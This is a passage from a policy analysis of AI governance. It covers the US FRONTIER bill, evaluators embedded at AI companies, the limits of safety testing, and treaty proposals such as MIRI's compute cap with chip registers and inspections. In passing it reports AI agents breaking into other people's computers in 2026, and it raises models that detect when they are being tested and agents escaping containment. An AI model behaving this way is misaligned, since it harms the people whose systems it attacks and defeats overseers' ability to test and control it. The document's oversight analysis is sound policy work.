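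Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also preparing a bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cited sources who considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Investigations may come sooner than a law. IAPP reported before the elections that House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress.

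The hardest dispute is over state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the broader draft from which FRONTIER came the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. From the right, Representative Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. FRONTIER's pre-emption is limited to catastrophic risk, but it would still block a proposal like the one in Massachusetts to require an independent evaluation every four months (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

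FRONTIER could also leave companies with no enforceable duty to follow any safety framework for some months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California and New York laws among those the bill is meant to displace. The bill sets no later start date for displacing them, but it gives companies up to a year to publish the new federal safety frameworks.

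The verifiers would take even longer to put in place. If FRONTIER became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until late December to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Mandatory evaluation might not start until 2029. Commerce would have its emergency powers immediately, but not the verifiers who are supposed to alert it.

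CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that a modest bill like FRONTIER is more likely to pass than a requirement for approval before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

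| | What they may see | What they may publish | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Their own reports, with narrow redactions if Anthropic requires them | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What their agreed scope covers | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Nothing |
| Verifiers under FRONTIER | Unredacted records, staff and systems, by law | The company publishes a redacted copy of their report | Nothing directly, but they must alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent danger |
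| US bank examiners | All of a bank's affairs, by law | Almost nothing | Their agency can order a bank to end a practice, remove its managers or help close it |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, which is an improvement on the terms for METR's review of the August risk report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. An evaluator who works inside a company can also notice things no one would think to include in a formal submission, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May and did not understand.

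AI companies give evaluators access by agreement and can decline to renew it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss an examiner for asking awkward questions. An evaluator that depends on this access for its research may hesitate to publish something that could end it. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of that pressure without giving evaluators the power to block a company's actions.

Bank supervision also shows that legal powers are not enough. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors did not force the bank to fix them in time. The warnings were confidential, so depositors and investors could not act on them. METR has less power than a bank examiner, but it can warn the public, which may sometimes be more useful.

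### Capture and exclusion

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The worry is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. FRONTIER reduces this danger by placing its heaviest duties on the largest companies. A startup that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years would mainly have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

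Large companies may gain more from weakening the rules than from making them expensive. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", as Bullock put it in a comment that Hashim quotes. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also wants competition, but among licensed verifiers that would lose their licences if their work proved inadequate.

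Licensing helps, but companies would still choose their verifier, much as banks have been able to choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to a regulator with a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that regulator. FRONTIER also gives licensed verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits, so losing the licence would be the main deterrent to careless work. That deterrent is weak for an existential risk, because a verifier's careless work might be discovered only when it led to a catastrophe. Having the government assign verifiers would be a simple improvement.

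Under FRONTIER's revenue test, a company that spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would not count as even a "large" developer, so it would not need a safety framework or a verifier. The emergency powers would still cover its models, but Commerce would have little chance of learning that they were needed.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint about approval before release. They cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model later, so a cautious regulator might refuse a model that it would allow as an online service. This would concentrate more of the technology in a few large companies, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A regulator could reduce this effect by considering only how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. That would protect most open models, though not one well ahead of the rest. The case for prior approval is strongest for such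 a model because nobody can undo its release.

### Power in the hands of the state

A government with the power to halt a model can use it to favour its friends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the June export controls forced Anthropic's models offline without public explanation. Will Duffield of Cato also raised a constitutional objection, calling a 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. Prior restraint means blocking speech before anyone hears it, which American courts rarely allow. It is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech, and a rule about dangerous abilities has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one about what a model says.

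FRONTIER would impose some of the limits that the Center for American Progress called for after the June episode. The Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. The bill would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk.

An administration could get around those limits by giving a different reason, such as a supply-chain risk. The Secretary is a political appointee who can overrule the bill's AI security official, and a provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days before an ordinary appeal reached a judge, long enough to seriously harm a company or pressure it into a favour. Amodei concludes that powerful AI cannot safely be entrusted entirely to governments or companies, and that each needs checks on its power. A bipartisan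 board whose members serve fixed terms would be a better place for this power than a cabinet department.

### Too few experts and no proof of safety

FRONTIER would require Commerce to write three sets of rules within 180 days, but it provides no budget for the new AI security office. Its only fee would cover the cost of registering developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized an OpenAI proposal for detailing how federal law would override state law while leaving most of the measurement methods and assessors to be developed. Using private verifiers spreads the work without adding qualified evaluators. METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies can pay evaluators far more than a government can.

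Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends FRONTIER because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change their methods as the science improves. That is sensible, but it does not help where no method exists yet.

Testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures. If a model behaves well in *n* independent test runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would therefore take about 3 million runs without a failure, and even those would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested.

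Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers check this by calculating from the failure rates of the parts, not by flying billions of test hours. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can't do the same for an AI model, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates, and two copies of the same model are likely to fail in the same way.

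Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, and inspectors can check whether its developer protects the weights and contains its agents. An approval rule based on these checks would have stopped some of the conduct seen in 2026, but approval would mean only that the model had passed the available tests. Requiring proof of safety would in practice ban highly capable models, because none can currently be proven safe.

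## Proposals for an international treaty or agency

A licensing law in the United States would not bind a developer in China. Advocates of a treaty want governments to accept common limits and check one another's compliance. Some advocates would stop only the models that fail a safety test, while others would halt nearly all frontier training, possibly for decades.

### A pause after a failed test

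Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let developers train models freely below a compute threshold. Above the threshold, a government safety institute such as Britain's would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

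Governments would not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because one that expects the tests to find nothing dangerous would give up little by signing. But the agreement would depend heavily on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The proposed terms also leave unclear what would happen when the institutes were unsure. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the duty to pause applies only if they determine that it does. Most examinations of a frontier model would probably support neither conclusion. Requiring a pause in those cases would halt much of frontier development, while allowing work to continue might mean that the treaty never halted anything.

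National institutes would mostly judge their own country's companies, because other countries' testers may not get the security clearance needed for deep access. The American institute might have to stop an American company while trusting a Chinese report that a Chinese model was safe. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could reduce suspicion through inspections, but each government would still have to enforce the pause at home.

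### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so states should stop anyone from building one until someone does.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
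|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The cap is a hundredth of the compute threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier model. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, and officials could exempt work on technology such as medical tools and self-driving cars. The draft also restricts research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient, let developers train a model across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips.

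MIRI's researchers expect that under their proposed treaty the world would lose some of AI's benefits and the United States would lose its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last for decades if the research went slowly.

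*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, an earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil (2023), proposed a threshold of only 10^21. The campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25. These thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, largely because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but leaves them to choose what to prohibit. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, which is less than four weeks away. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Britain plans to seek agreement on much broader principles in 2027.

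Unlike a compute cap, a prohibition on conduct still applies when developers learn to build the same model with less computing power. But it may take effect too late. A ban on AI systems breaking into other people's computers would have caught four leading developers in 2026, but only after the break-ins. To prevent such break-ins, governments would also have to require precautions, such as secure barriers around models under test, which again raises the question of who inspects those precautions.

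### Who would decide

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run the treaty by consensus through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. This structure reflects who builds frontier AI, and neither country would be likely to accept a smaller role. People in other countries would be subject to limits set by two governments that they cannot vote out.

Many people would prefer an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported in 2023. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters of this World AI Cooperation Organization. An agency for cooperation is much easier to create than one that can inspect its host's data centres, and American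 officials would probably distrust an agency in Shanghai as much as Chinese officials would distrust one in Washington.

An agency could also certify countries instead of companies. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others in which each certified country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A similar trade rule helped the ozone treaty spread. The AI restrictions would work well on countries that want to buy or sell AI, but less well on the United States or China, which have large markets of their own.

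The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a more democratic body, a global citizens' assembly. Organisers of such assemblies choose members by lot, as with a jury, and the members hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. A global assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. It would represent the people who bear the risk far better than a council of two governments would. It could address how much risk is acceptable, a question the companies' own frameworks have mostly avoided. However, it could not carry out inspections, and governments could ignore its recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly unfiltered, but he dropped or weakened many of them after it reported in 2020.

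### How inspectors would check

To verify a training cap, MIRI's draft treaty would first require each country to give the treaty's technical body a register of its larger groups of AI chips within 120 days. The register would include the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Officials would have to witness the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

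New chips are easier to register than old ones because few factories make them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories made nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record every chip as it left these factories. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

Countries would then have to declare their data centres. The rule would apply to any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a declared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

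Inspectors would next have to find out how the declared chips were being used. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the owner could still run models for customers but could not efficiently train a large one. This would become less effective if researchers learned to train models over slow connections, which is one reason for the ban on such research.

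Inspectors could also ask the owner for a record of the work and check it without repeating the whole job, by rerunning randomly chosen pieces on other computers. If the owner falsified 5% of the record and each rerun reliably exposed a false entry, inspectors who reran 100 pieces would catch the fraud with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. But the technique is still at an early stage, and it reveals nothing about chips that the owner never declared.

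Chips that report their own use would be more convenient than inspectors with cameras. According to a 2024 estimate cited in MIRI's draft, it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist a hostile government. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person, and chips whose use they could not verify would have to stay off.

The remaining task is to find undeclared sites. Scher points out that an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a medium or large town. Intelligence agencies could look for the buildings, heat and electricity demand, while investigators followed sales records and heard from whistleblowers. A country that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves these inspections by consensus,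 so negotiators would have to ensure that neither founding member could block an inspection of itself.

### What hidden chips could do

Someone with 16 top chips could legally keep them off the register. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and spends half its time on useful work, together they perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 useful operations a second. Reaching the cap of 10^24 would take 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which H100s can do twice as fast. On either estimate, breaking the cap with 16 chips would be impractical.

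Larger secret sites are a more serious problem. The table uses the same assumptions for these sites and also lists how long each would take to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

| Undeclared chips | MIRI's view of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal to leave unregistered | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 8 months | 63 years |
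| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 23 days |

A site with 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at MIRI's prices, might escape detection and could exceed the treaty's cap in under a month. The treaty therefore could not reliably enforce the cap against a determined government. It could still prevent the larger training runs that matter most for now, because the same site would need six years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a site that could finish one within a year would probably be large enough to detect.

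Open defiance would be faster, since a country that expelled the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 23 days. Sanctions rarely work that quickly. MIRI's researchers considered proposing that the world's AI chips be destroyed, which might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided that monitoring would preserve more of AI's benefits. Their plan therefore relies on other countries to act quickly, if necessary by disrupting the project. Scher listed destroying infrastructure as one option. That might work against a small country, but it could start a war if the target were a nuclear power.

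### Why a fixed cap weakens

How long a secret site needs also depends on how efficiently people can train models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold. The next table shows how much computing power a developer would need with today's methods to match a legal run of 10^24 carried out in later years.

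| Years after the treaty | If efficiency triples each year | If it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

If training methods became six times more efficient each year, a model trained within the cap after three years would match one that takes more than 10^26 operations today. The 16 unregistered chips would also become more dangerous. They would need four years to match a present-day run of 10^24 operations using today's methods, eight months using next year's, and 40 days using those of the year after.

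The council could keep lowering the cap, but offsetting sixfold yearly gains would mean cutting it below 10^22 within three years. The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall just as fast, from 16 to less than half a chip after two years, which a powerful gaming computer could match. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try. The council's rules would make even modest changes difficult. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold for 30 days in an emergency, but after that the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could let the cap weaken by withholding consent.

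This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. If the restriction worked, efficiency would improve much more slowly than in the table. An American law of 1946 provides some precedent, since it made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a better algorithm can fit on a laptop, and Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

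It has probably weakened since he said so. In 2025 MIRI's researchers judged that people could safely keep running existing models, because those models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research needed for superintelligence. METR's 2026 review of automated research at Anthropic casts doubt on that. A treaty that allowed people to run such models would have to stop them from being used for the forbidden research, which is much harder than counting chips.

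### Diplomacy so far

Existing international agreements do almost none of what the proposed treaties would do. The declaration that governments produced at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi is not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on how powerful a model may be, so a company could train a superintelligence without breaching it. Governments can also choose how to apply its principles to private companies, do not have to apply it to national security, and can mostly exclude research on unreleased systems.

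A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents has a narrower purpose than a treaty. If one country's AI agents escaped and broke into the other's power grid, its officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for an attack. The channel would be valuable and would require little of either side. But it would not limit what either country builds, and a government could use it only for incidents it knows about and is willing to admit.

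The summer's break-ins made the subject much more prominent at the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, describes in *Statement* a week in which the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

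Aguirre welcomed these speeches but wanted every country to adopt licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself. The declaration falls far short of those measures. Twenty-two countries are also a small share of the UN's 193 members, and the leading American developers answer to a president who has ruled out an international scheme.

Britain wants to continue in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a good place to reach the two countries that matter most, but it works by consensus, so the compact will probably contain only what both can accept.

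Some advocates would start with national laws instead. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain seek to ban the technology. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Burnham, however, has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. A British ban would directly stop few of the leading projects, but Britain could more credibly ask other states to accept a limit if it had already done so itself.

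### The fear of losing to a rival

Opponents of a treaty worry that a careful country would stop while a rival cheated and won. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, explains why neither leading country wants enforceable limits. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. Both governments hope that AI will bring them a lasting advantage.

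The objection is very strong against a country stopping alone. MIRI's own researchers estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) replies that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity. Scher similarly thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners too. If every government believed this, they would see cheating as suicidal, and even a poorly verified treaty might hold.

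A government could reject that argument even if it thought AI was dangerous. Suppose it thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be nine times as bad as getting one first would be good. If it counts that benefit as 1 and puts the chance of losing control at 5%, the expected value of cheating is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5, so it cheats. At 20%, the expected value is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, so it does not. The break-even point is 10%. Serious experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so two governments could each take expert advice and reach opposite conclusions.

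Even a government that put the existential risk from superintelligence at 20% might race to build it if it expected its rival to do so anyway, since it would face the danger either way and might as well try to be first. Verification can convince such a government that its rival has stopped, but it would do little to dissuade a government that thinks superintelligence is safe and worth having. A treaty therefore requires some agreement about the risk as well as good inspectors.

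The commercial value of AI makes agreement harder. Scher contrasts the market for ozone-destroying chemicals, worth about $10 billion when governments restricted them, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets yearly sales against the value of a whole company, but AI is still a far more valuable industry. Chatham House's figures for 2025 include an expected $98 billion of AI investment in China alone.

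### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks, and the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms. They warn that the response to a crisis can be bad if nobody has prepared for it, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving safety institutes formal emergency powers and setting up direct lines between governments.

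The response to Chernobyl only partly supports them. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, but they took another eight years to adopt one on power plant safety, which left enforcement to each country. A crisis can evidently produce quick agreement on sharing information, but accepting limits on what a country may build is a much bigger concession. The response to the AI break-ins of 2026 has so far followed the same pattern, with many calls for disclosure but no binding limits.

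In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". For an existential risk he has the better argument, because governments might not survive the crisis that finally persuades them. But his argument does not make agreement more likely, so Chatham House's claim, which is a prediction about politics, can also be right.

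International law offers a way to begin without a new treaty. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal efforts. NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a similar case from the legal scholar Jon Truby, who relies on existing principles such as protection of life and a state's duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm across its borders. Truby also wants a UN-backed emergency plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication.

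In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states' duty to prevent harm applies to climate change and includes regulating private companies. The General Assembly could ask the court a similar question about AI, and no single country could veto the request. An answer would give campaigners and national courts something to cite. But the court's advice is not binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction, so a favourable opinion would put pressure on the two governments but would not itself stop any training runs.

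Governments could also start registering chips before they agree on any limit. A register would help enforce either a cap or a pause after a failed test, and it would reveal much less about a company's methods than inspecting its models would. Registering chips gets harder the longer governments wait, because factories keep producing chips that someone would later have to find.
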